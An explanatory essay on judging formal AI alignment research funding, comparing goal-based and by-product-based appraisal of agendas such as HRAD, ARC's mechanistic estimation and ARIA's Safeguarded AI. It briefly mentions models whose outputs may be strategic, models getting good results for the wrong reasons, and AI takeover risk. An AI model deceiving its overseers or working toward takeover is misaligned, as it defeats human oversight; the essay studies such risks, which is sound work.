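# Judging formal AI alignment research by its stated goals or by its expected by-products

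## Formal alignment research and two ways to judge it

Formal alignment research is the attempt to make advanced artificial intelligence safe using mathematics. Researchers try to define safe behaviour exactly and to find theorems, proofs or well-founded calculations that show when a system will keep to it. Most programmes have very ambitious goals and will probably not reach them, but they may still produce useful by-products, such as concepts, software and trained people. A funder can therefore judge a programme by how likely it is to reach its goal or by what it is likely to produce along the way, and these two criteria often favour different programmes.

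AI alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, though some definitions are stricter than others. The definition in the glossary of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers a system's behaviour, goals and values, with a note that current work mostly concerns behaviour. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) reserves the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Reliability is the hard part, because a system can pass every test its developers run and still do harm in a situation the tests left out.

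Most alignment work is empirical: developers train a model, test it, and train it again when they find something wrong. A formal alignment agenda is a research programme that seeks safe AI mainly through mathematical definitions, theorems or proofs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, shows the difference by comparing two conditions for releasing a system. Under ordinary evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to the model, estimate from the answers how often it is unsafe, and release it if the rate falls below some limit. The formal condition is stronger:

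for every condition C in the family I, the probability of an unsafe outcome under C ≤ the limit

Here I is an infinite family of circumstances that might arise when the system is in use. A test can reveal a danger, but a clean result gives little confidence about untested circumstances. The formal condition covers every circumstance in I, provided that someone can define I and "unsafe" mathematically and then prove the inequality. Nobody can yet do this for the most capable models. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, quantitative methods could not give strong assurance about how such systems behave as of July 2026.

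Three agendas give an idea of the range.

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how an agent should reason and decide, including an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The work has long been centred at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Researchers in its most ambitious branch, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), seek complete and principled descriptions of such reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein compared this aim to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess, which described the game as a tree of moves. The full tree is far too big for a program to search, but they argued that without Shannon's description programmers could hardly have justified their confidence in any shortcut.

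Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, look for mathematical explanations of what trained neural networks do. They hope to use a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, and then to train it until that estimate is acceptably small. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says they will accept good approximations without proof, which makes ARC's standard looser than Dalrymple's.

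Safeguarded AI is a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under Dalrymple's original plan, AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, and set a limit on the probability of harm. Another AI would search for a proof that a control system stays within the limit, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof before anyone switched the system on. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that ARIA has since changed course.

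### The terms of the judgement

An agenda's stated goal is the result its researchers say they are trying to reach and ask to be judged by. The goal can have several levels, including partial successes that the researchers name in advance. Dalrymple, for example, wrote that any one of three demonstrations would make his programme valuable and that all three together would mark out a path to safe transformative AI. His furthest hope was a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could use this approach to reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years.

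A by-product is anything else the agenda yields, good or bad. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff set out to formalise induction, the step from past observations to predictions. Soares and Fallenstein credit that effort with several useful tools, including Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

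That example also shows why a by-product's worth is easy to overstate. Andrey Kolmogorov independently reached the same measure and published it in 1965, so the world would still have had it without Solomonoff, perhaps a little later. The counterfactual value of a result is its value minus the value of what would have existed without the work. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived a formula for the expected benefit of each dollar spent on research, and considered it essential to compare a world in which someone makes the extra investment with one in which nobody does. ARIA uses a rough version of this comparison to choose its programmes, which are supposed to pursue things unlikely to happen without the agency. Soares and Fallenstein applied the same reasoning to research topics. They called program verification, the mathematical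 checking of software, crucial to reliable systems, but left it out of their agenda mainly because many people were already studying it.

Marginal value is the extra value that the next unit of money or labour produces. It can differ greatly from the average value per unit spent so far. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* suggests logarithmic returns as a first approximation, which means that each doubling of a field's resources adds about the same amount of progress. On that assumption, an extra £10,000 does about ten times as much good in a field that has had £1 million as in one that has had £10 million. The next grant may therefore do more good in an obscure field than in a celebrated one.

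### One sum and two reviewers

These terms fit together in a simple account of what a grant is worth:

**value of a grant = (chance of reaching the goal × value if reached × share due to the grant) + counterfactual by-products − harms − the best alternative use of the money**

The "share due to the grant" needs the most care. Suppose a theorem has a 2% chance of being proved with the grant and a 1.5% chance without it. The grant accounts for half a percentage point of the 2%, so its share is 25%. If the theorem would certainly have been proved later anyway, the grant's contribution is only the years gained. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) reasons in much the same way about ARC, which he directs. He puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, expects success to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a lot, and says that doing the work now makes success significantly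 more likely.

The expected value of a project's by-products is an average over the cases where the project succeeds and where it fails, because some by-products will appear either way and others only if the work goes well. It excludes anything already counted as part of the goal.

Harms are a separate term so that a reviewer does not overlook them among the benefits. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) records the worry that HRAD research might speed up AI capabilities and so leave less time for safety. Wei Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory. Dalrymple expected that the machine-learning part of his programme, if it succeeded, would make misuse of AI substantially easier, and he planned to keep that part in a secure environment while publishing the theory.

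The last term is the effect of spending the same money elsewhere. It has to include the goals, by-products and harms of the alternative grant, or the comparison is unfair. Where skilled people are scarcer than money, it should also include the work they would otherwise have done.

A hypothetical case shows how much a reviewer's judgment depends on which terms they consider. Two teams ask a foundation for the same amount of money. One wants to prove a theorem that would bound how often a certain kind of network can fail. The other wants to build a general system for certifying AI. That team will almost certainly fall short, but along the way it will write proof-checking software that many engineers could use. One unit of value is the good the foundation's next-best grant of that size would do.

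| | Theorem | Certification system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal | 2% | 0.5% |
| Value if reached | 300 | 300 |
| Share due to the grant | 25% | 20% |
| Goal term (the three multiplied) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual by-products | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Harms | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Best alternative use | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Value of the grant** | **0.6** | **0.7** |

Ana and Ben review both proposals and accept every number in the table, but they rank the proposals in opposite order. Ana looks only at the goal term. She puts the theorem first and would turn down the certification system because its 0.3 is less than the 1.0 that the money could yield elsewhere. Ben looks only at by-products, so he would fund the certification system and turn down the theorem, whose by-products fall below the same threshold. The full sum favours funding both proposals, and their totals are almost equal.

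That near-tie depends heavily on the estimate of the theorem's chance. If the chance were 3%, the theorem's grant would be worth 1.35, nearly double the other. At 1% it would be worth −0.15, and the foundation should spend the money elsewhere. Few reviewers could tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the calculation cannot settle a close contest by itself. It is useful because it shows Ana and Ben that they are arguing about what to count.

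### Beforehand and afterwards, project and people

The same agenda can look different before a grant and after it. British government guidance, in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), uses "appraisal" for assessing a proposal before approval and "evaluation" for assessing it once it has been carried out. Everything in the table above is appraisal, so all its numbers are forecasts.

Evaluators know what happened, but this helps less than one might expect when an agenda was a long shot. Suppose one expert gave an agenda a 10% chance of success, another gave it 1%, and it failed. The first expert had given failure a 90% chance and the second 99%, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by only about 52 to 48. Failure alone therefore cannot show that the grant was a mistake. Intermediate results are more informative, especially if the researchers said in advance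 what they expected to find and by when.

By-products raise the opposite difficulty, because an evaluator who can list them afterwards may credit the original decision with their full value. When the grant was made, each was one possibility among many, so a fair appraisal would have multiplied its value by a modest probability. Even in hindsight, an evaluator can only estimate what would have existed without the grant. A past record is most useful as evidence about the next grant. The money already spent is irrelevant to that decision, but past results can change both the chance of success and the by-products that a reviewer should expect.

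Judging a project also differs from judging the people who work on it. An excellent mathematician may spend three years on a conjecture that turns out to be false. For the theoretical part of Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple leaned towards funding people rather than projects. ARIA would pay researchers to start on one or two problems each, let them switch as often as every month, and judge them largely by how much they built on one another's results. A good researcher whose first project failed would therefore lose little. One risk is that a small group could build on its own results for years without getting any closer to safe AI.

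What counts as a by-product depends on whether one is judging an organisation or its research agenda. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, began within ARC as ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page. Anyone judging ARC as an organisation can fairly give it some credit for METR. A reviewer of ARC's theoretical agenda would have to show that the theory led to the evaluations, or at least that it drew in the people who started them. Otherwise, METR is evidence for backing ARC's staff but little evidence about the value of explaining neural networks mathematically.

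### The case for each yardstick

The best reason to judge formal alignment research by its goals is that outsiders can then find out if it is failing, which they could not do if it promised only "insights". Goals also tell researchers which problems to leave alone. Christiano calls the present plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) "a specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of learning so within six to twelve months. One weak spot, according to the ARC account, is the problem of describing the structure that training puts into a network. Good toy examples would be a huge win by that account, and continued failure to produce them would be a huge red flag.

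This argument is weaker for agendas whose goals cannot yet be tested. Soares and Fallenstein divided formal understanding into knowing exactly what problem a system should solve and knowing why that particular system will solve it, and they accepted that the second part must wait until smarter-than-human systems exist. A reviewer of agent foundations in 2014 could check whether a definition was clear or a theorem correct, but not whether either would make an AI safe.

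The best argument for counting by-products is that basic research has often proved valuable in ways the researchers weren't looking for. Solomonoff's formalisation of induction is a fair example from this field. Some sixty years later, ARC's researchers are using the related idea of Kolmogorov complexity to try to describe what a network has learned, which no reviewer in the 1960s could have forecast. By-products can also appear when the main goal is still decades away or has already failed, so a funder who counts them need not rely entirely on one very uncertain probability.

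The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a famous success and nobody keeps a matching list of formalisms that led nowhere. By-products are also difficult to use for choosing between agendas. Rice and Manheim use the term "incidental utility" for the modest defence of HRAD, which is that the research yields something useful for AI safety, whether or not it is the most important work to do. They find this easier to defend than the claim that alignment is hopeless without HRAD, but less interesting, since it gives no guidance on which agenda to prefer. Ben's figure of 1.6 for the certification system would have given that guidance, unlike the vaguer "some useful software".

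## Estimating the chance that an agenda reaches its goal

In the foundation's choice between a theorem and a certification system, raising the theorem's chance of success from 2% to 3% more than doubled the value of the grant. A reviewer can estimate such a chance from smaller judgements that others can check and dispute, though nobody can measure it.

The reviewer first states the goal so that anyone could tell if the team had failed. A team can hardly fail to "improve our understanding of agents", but it can clearly fail to "prove an upper bound on how often networks of this kind go wrong". The reviewer then lists what would have to be true for the team to succeed and gives each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The theorem's 2% might be the product of a 50% chance that it is true as stated, a 20% chance that, if it is true, present methods could prove it, and a 20%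 chance that, if they could, this team would find the proof within three years. The deadline matters because with unlimited time the last figure might be close to 100%.

The reviewer asks how much success would matter, and how much of it would be due to the grant, only after estimating the chance of success. If the team proves the theorem but no developer can use it, the project has reached a goal of little value. A reviewer who lowers both the chance of success and its value because the theorem may be useless has counted the same doubt twice.

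HRAD's goal is hard even to state. Rice and Manheim found four separate arguments for the research. One is the modest claim of incidental utility. Another is "deconfusion", the hope that theory will clear up muddled ideas about agents so that people can think properly about safety. The other two are more demanding. One is that theory will let someone specify a safe agent precisely, and the other is that it will let researchers predict how advanced AI systems behave. A theory could clear up a confusion about decision-making without helping anyone predict what a neural network will do. Anyone estimating the chance that HRAD "works" therefore has to say which of these they mean.

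### Dewey's estimate for HRAD

In 2017, Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI the year before despite strong reservations about its research. That year he estimated the chance that HRAD, if it reached a high level of maturity, would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time anyone could first build an advanced AI. His estimate was about 20% if people had done little other alignment research and about 10% if they had done a reasonable amount. He considered 10% the right figure for making decisions.

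Much of his doubt was about whether the theory would apply to real systems. HRAD researchers want axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, and Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI. The nearest precedents were Solomonoff's theory of induction and AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run, and neither seemed to have helped with real systems. He also thought that engineers might have to approximate the axioms to make them practical to compute, and that the approximations could lack the properties that made the axioms attractive. For these reasons, he put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%.

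HRAD also had few strong advocates among AI researchers, even among those who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Dewey did not consider this decisive, because he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy although few professional philosophers championed it. But a handful of philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely had persuaded him of its value, and he had no comparable testimony that HRAD was good AI research.

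The drop from 20% to 10% came from a rival approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Dewey thought such a system would not need to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a rough idea of what people want would lead it to check with them before doing anything drastic. He was about 75% confident that this research was more promising than HRAD. If that meant a 75% chance that the rival works, and HRAD would then add nothing, the estimate would be 20% × 25%, or 5%. Dewey's 10% is double that, which leaves room for HRAD to help even if the rival succeeds, or to be especially useful if it fails.

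Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called Dewey's account of the case for HRAD a decent summary but disputed its comparison of HRAD with AIXI. He said AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and pointed out that Bayesian reasoning helps researchers justify methods in modern machine learning. He also denied that MIRI expected anyone to prove an AI literally safe. He worried about early design choices that look minor but are very hard to undo, like the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which has caused security flaws for decades.

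The disagreement is largely about which precedents to count. Complete axiomatic descriptions of AI systems have almost never succeeded. Basic theory has often been fruitful, although people who remember Shannon and Turing have usually forgotten the theories that came to nothing. Dewey's comparison is closer to what HRAD researchers said they wanted to produce, and it gives strong reason to doubt that precise specification will succeed. Soares's examples fit the goal of deconfusion better, and Dewey's evidence has little bearing on that goal.

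Events since 2017 have supported half of Dewey's argument. He thought HRAD was least likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would resemble the machine learning of his day, and the most capable systems are now neural networks. His alternative, drawn largely from Paul Christiano's writing, has done less well. Christiano now says in *Returning to ARC* that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

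### Christiano's estimate for ARC

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. The figure matches Dewey's but describes a different event.

| | Dewey on HRAD (2017) | Christiano on ARC (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What has about a 10% chance | Mature HRAD work significantly helps researchers build aligned AI | ARC achieves its most ambitious technical goals |
| Assumes that the theory has matured | Yes | No |
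| Includes the theory's usefulness | Yes | No, he judges that separately |
| Deadline | About when advanced AI becomes possible | Before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's labour obsolete |

To compare the two estimates, a reviewer would have to multiply Dewey's figure by the chance that HRAD matures in time. If that chance were 30%, HRAD's overall chance of helping would be 3%. The reviewer would also have to lower Christiano's figure to account for the possibility that ARC succeeds technically but developers do not use the result.

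A footnote to *Returning to ARC* states the ambitious goals. ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks' behaviour automatically and efficiently, using methods that work for networks trained on real-world data. It would also have to use the resulting estimates to answer questions that ordinary testing cannot answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the network.

Christiano then says what the work is worth. He expects ARC's next few years, together with some smaller paths to impact, to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. If all of it came from the ambitious goals, the sum would be:

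**2% = 10% × (cut in risk if ARC succeeds × share of success due to present work)**

Ignoring the smaller paths, the bracket must equal 20%. For instance, success might halve the risk, and work done now might account for 40% of the chance of success, raising it from 6% to 10%. An 80% cut in risk and a 25% share would fit equally well, and Christiano describes both factors only in words. Since his total includes the smaller paths, the bracket should be somewhat lower. If those paths supplied a quarter of the benefit, it would be 15%.

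The 10% can be broken down in a similar way, because Christiano thinks success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself, and he gives this less than even odds. If the odds were 90% and 45%, there would be about a 40% chance of both bets succeeding. For the total to be 10%, everything else, including real-world data and the deadline, would then need about a 25% chance of working out.

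### How ARC's plan would work

Sampling, the obvious way to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, works badly for rare events. It involves running the network on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent things go wrong together, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is one in a billion billion, so a tester would need roughly a billion billion runs to see it happen once. Someone who knew about the three parts could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

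ARC hopes to exploit structure of this kind with mechanistic estimators, which predict a network's behaviour from its weights without extrapolating from sampled outputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its researchers follow a working rule of never assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the rule with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score after a mathematician has checked 100 numbers and found that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives 20/100, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the two scores are equally common and that each number's score is independent of the others. The checked numbers then add 20 to the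 total and the rest add an expected zero, so its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. If the scores do behave like coin flips, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate will be far closer to it than the sampling estimate.

It could also be badly wrong if either assumption fails. When ARC wrote, mathematicians had proved the first assumption but not the second. ARC noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. ARC's bet allows such assumptions to fail, as long as each failure has a reason that researchers can add to the estimator as advice.

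The matching sampling principle turns this hope into a conjecture. For every type of network, according to ARC, there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, provided that it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be at most some fixed multiple of the network's own size. For any number of samples N, the estimator must satisfy:

**average squared error ≤ average variance of the output ÷ N, in roughly the time that N runs of the network take**

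The right-hand side is the error that sampling would give. ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The current version averages the error over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for the explanation to contain all the answers. A stronger version adds that a program can build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as training. Using such a method might double the cost of making a model. A computer would use the explanation, and people might find it as unreadable as the network itself.

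Sampling misses rare catastrophes, but ARC thinks matching it could be enough. It expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. This is a hope, and the evidence for it so far comes mostly from untrained networks.

The Alignment Research Center plans to record each piece of a network's structure as training creates it, because analysing the finished network might be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would, and training might produce weights that are just as hard to interpret.

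### What ARC has shown

The best results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of network in which each layer feeds the next, without running any inputs through it. The method tracks statistics called cumulants, which include the neurons' average values, how those values vary together, and higher-order statistics that describe departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's cumulants and the weights, then reads off the average output at the last layer.

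For a fixed number of layers, the method can provably reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%, where sampling would almost always have returned zero.

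That last result is closest to ARC's purpose, but the networks had random weights. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks become very deep.

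A public contest has tested that weakness. When ARC announced it with the competition company AIcrowd, ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. The first phase used networks 32 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep, so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. The first phase is only moderate evidence against ARC, because ARC's prediction was about the best possible methods and its researchers already knew that depth was a problem. A funder should still take the first phase's result into account, because the networks that matter for safety are deep.

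Trained networks are harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as weights. ARC has mostly studied the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One with 10 parameters handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Researchers explained this error rate almost exactly by dividing the possible inputs into regions and checking each one. For a network with 32 parameters, they used approximate symmetries to save work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

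The researchers got stuck on a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several neurons do (one tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent) and used the idea to build by hand a larger network that is right 99% of the time. But they could not use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of the original network's accuracy. ARC would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough. The largest AI models have trillions of parameters, billions of times as many as this network.

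### Objections from inside and ARC's answer

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. His biggest worry was about facts that a network has simply picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in training, and nothing inside the network explains why. Any explanation of the network has to leave some facts like this unexplained. But if it also leaves unexplained why the model behaves well when asked to, it leaves out what ARC wants to find out. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts can be treated this way.

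He also worried that a program rewarded for finding deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the network responsible for deception. This could happen because a model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. Models also use search engines and other software, whose behaviour the models' weights cannot fully explain. A company might also add new training to an old model, in which case ARC would have missed the start of the process and might have to ask for a new model.

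Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had become more ambitious. In a purely computational setting such as chess, ARC now intends to explain everything, including how much losing a queen reduces a particular program's chance of winning. It accepts unexplained facts only where the data come from the outside world, and there it would prefer the simplest facts that let it derive the network's behaviour. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

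This settles where to draw the line in chess but makes the task much harder. For real data, it settles the question only partly, since someone must still decide which facts about the world to include. Christiano accepts that this work remains but expects it to be easier than explaining networks. Even a less ambitious version of the agenda depends on handling facts learned from data. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC under Christiano, once argued that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable without the rest of the plan. After discussing it with Matolcsi, he agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid this problem.

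Other parts of the plan have barely begun. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, and the ARC researcher who describes the plan calls this the most neglected part. The researcher cannot say how ARC would detect a model that gets good results for the wrong reasons, and doubts that colleagues could either. ARC lists this kind of detection as optional.

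### How soon failure could show

Christiano's window of 6 to 12 months for discovering failure is more believable under the bolder plan, because ARC's researchers can no longer excuse a failure in chess by saying that some facts have no explanation. In replies to readers of *Returning to ARC*, he says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to drop any method that does not scale as well as training. For chess programs, a good explanation should predict how often one beats another, using less computation than playing the games would take.

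A reviewer can decide in advance how much such a result would matter. Suppose the reviewer gives ARC a 10% chance of success, and the milestone is an automatic method for the 432-parameter network within a year. The reviewer thinks ARC has a 60% chance of reaching the milestone if the agenda is going to succeed, and a 10% chance if it is going to fail. Missing the milestone would then lower the estimate of success from 10% to about 5%, and reaching it would raise the estimate to 40%. These numbers are invented, but writing such estimates down early makes it harder to explain away a disappointing year. Matolcsi did something similar without numbers when he said he would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks performing different tasks, and would then have some hope for realistic cases.

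### Where the estimates go wrong

Multiplying the chances of a long list of conditions as if they were independent can make almost any project look hopeless. Five conditions with a 50% chance each give a total of about 3% this way. But research problems are seldom independent, since an insight that solves one often helps with the next. If the first condition has a 50% chance and each later one rises to 80% once the earlier ones hold, the total is about 20%. Leaving conditions out makes the estimate too high, and people tend to forget the dull ones, such as whether a company would pay for the method.

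The chance of success and the value of success can be related. Very fast AI progress would leave ARC less time and could also make a takeover more likely. ARC would then be least likely to succeed when success would matter most, so multiplying the average chance of success by the average benefit would overestimate the expected benefit.

The people making the estimates usually have a stake in them. *Returning to ARC* is partly a recruitment notice by ARC's director. Christiano has also given up other options to do this work, which is some evidence that he is sincere but doesn't show that he is right. Matolcsi understood that his colleagues gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance, but people who thought it hopeless would presumably have worked elsewhere, as he now does. His own estimate is about 0%. He says that, with so much at stake, any higher number would have obliged him to keep working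 at ARC. That is a reason to discount his estimate, though his technical objections can be judged separately.

Outsiders have less at stake but often lack the background. Matolcsi spent more than a year at ARC and still could not describe the plan in a way that satisfied Christiano and Mark Xu, another researcher there. An outside expert with a few papers and two weeks to read them would probably do worse. Dewey faced this problem with the professors who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, so he checked whether they had described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately. They generally had, and he gave their low opinion of the work some weight, though he gave more to his own technical advisers, whom he had questioned at length. His test is easy to copy. Before asking reviewers for a probability, an evaluator can ask them to state the goal and the main obstacle in words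 that the researchers would accept.

### Theory now, or AI labour later

How much a grant contributes to an agenda's success also depends on who else might do the work, and before long that could be AI. If AI systems soon become much better than people at mathematics, a funder might do better to save the money and have AI work on the problem later.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues against waiting. If existing methods break down, he expects efforts to delay dangerous AI to gain months or years, and he expects that time to be chaotic. People will be busy with immediate threats, AI systems may still be poor at conceptual research, and humans may not be able to check unfamiliar ideas fast enough to rely on them. He also doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see how today's methods fail. He believes his 2016 description of what transformative AI would look like fits the systems of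 2026 well, and he expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI.

In 2017, Dewey and Soares disagreed about timing. Dewey thought that if AI safety needed HRAD, failures in earlier, weaker systems would probably reveal it. He made an exception for failures that appear only in very capable systems. Soares answered that methods for directing an AI's reasoning at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise late in development.

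The case for waiting is strongest where a computer can score the answers. ARC's estimation problems are increasingly of this kind, and ARC set up its contest partly to see what language models could do with them. Christiano is also hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible. ARC wrote in the contest announcement that language models are rapidly getting better at such well-defined problems. This progress is weaker evidence that they can choose the right problem, and ARC needed years to arrive at the matching sampling principle. Funding for researchers now probably does more good if they spend it on finding the right problems and on tests that would expose a wrong answer.

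Waiting also changes Christiano's calculation. If ARC's present work accounts for 40% of its 10% chance of success, the chance without that work would be 6%. If later AI labour could raise that 6% to 8%, the present work's share would fall to 20%, and it would reduce the risk of a takeover by a relative 1% instead of 2%. Christiano says one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that the same people could work on applying existing alignment methods. He thinks developers could push those methods much harder than they do, and in the 70–80% of cases where the methods can work in principle, a takeover could still happen because nobody applied them well enough.

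## Finding and valuing by-products

If Christiano's estimate is right, ARC has about a 90% chance of missing its most ambitious goals, which would leave its funders with only partial successes and by-products. Other formal alignment agendas may be even less likely to achieve theirs. By-products are easier to predict than breakthroughs, but they are easy to overvalue because almost any research produces something that someone later mentions.

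### Six kinds of by-product

A concept is often the easiest by-product to use, since other people can adopt it without the mathematics. ARC's researchers posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to extract what a model internally represents as true when its output might be strategic. They wanted a solution, but the problem itself turned out to be useful. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) takes up the problem and tries to solve it with a market. A market maker keeps offering prices on a claim, and language models trade at those prices as they introduce new evidence or reasoning steps.

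Theorems are harder to reuse but can be more surprising. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains one that researchers connected with MIRI proved in 2014. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two computer programs play it once and can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make them both cooperate, so the statement "both FairBots cooperate" meets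 Löb's condition and is provable.

That theorem later led to software. Levine says that Duclaux and colleagues have written the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and have built an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

Research also trains people. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) reports a project from a fellowship at PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation, with two mentors from AIXI Labs. The paper contains new theorems about prediction, but Kusum's training may turn out to be more valuable.

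A by-product can be a new organisation, such as METR. Beth Barnes started its team within ARC in 2022, and the team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. At the end of 2023 the team became independent and took the name METR. ARC contributed mainly by hosting the team, since testing what a model can do requires none of ARC's theory of neural networks.

Finally, a negative result can stop other researchers from wasting their time. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant of MIRI explained why an AI could not simply choose its actions using the probabilities from logical induction, a method he and his colleagues had published the year before. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, cite this failure when comparing that approach with their own theory of decisions.

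### How to credit a by-product

A list like this shows that by-products exist, but a reviewer still has to decide how much credit the agenda deserves for each. There are five steps:

1. Name the output precisely enough for someone else to find it.
2. Name who used it and what they used it for. Before a grant, name the likely users.
3. Ask whether it would have appeared anyway, and when.
4. Count it once.
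5. Discount the result for the chance that the output never appears or that nobody uses it, and for the optimism of whoever made the forecast.

Ben's figure of 1.6 for the certification system shows how the steps work. Suppose all of it comes from the proof-checking software. The team has an 80% chance of finishing the software, and engineers then have a 50% chance of adopting it. If they do, it will produce 2 units of value a year for ten years. But another group would release something similar two years later, so the grant earns credit for only two of the ten years:

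**80% × 50% × 2 units a year × 2 years = 1.6**

A reviewer who forgot about the other group would arrive at 8. The adoption estimate may also be too optimistic. If teams like this one usually overestimate adoption by a factor of two, the 50% should be 25%, the by-products are worth 0.8, and the value of the whole grant falls from 0.7 to −0.1. A reviewer can use evidence from other sciences to help set this discount, and can separately check whether the foundation would do better to pay for the software directly.

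The third step is usually the hardest. Barnes might well have started her team somewhere else if ARC had not existed. If that would have taken a year longer, ARC deserves credit for one year of METR's work, plus any lasting difference its support made, but not for everything METR has done since.

The other common mistake is double counting. A reviewer who lists METR as an organisation, its staff as trained people and its tests as methods has counted much the same work three times. The mistake can also occur between grants. If two grants were both essential to a result, the counterfactual value of each is the full value of the result, because the result would not exist if either grant were missing. A funder who adds the two values together will report twice the value that the grants produced.

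### Use in later research, or a place in the final solution

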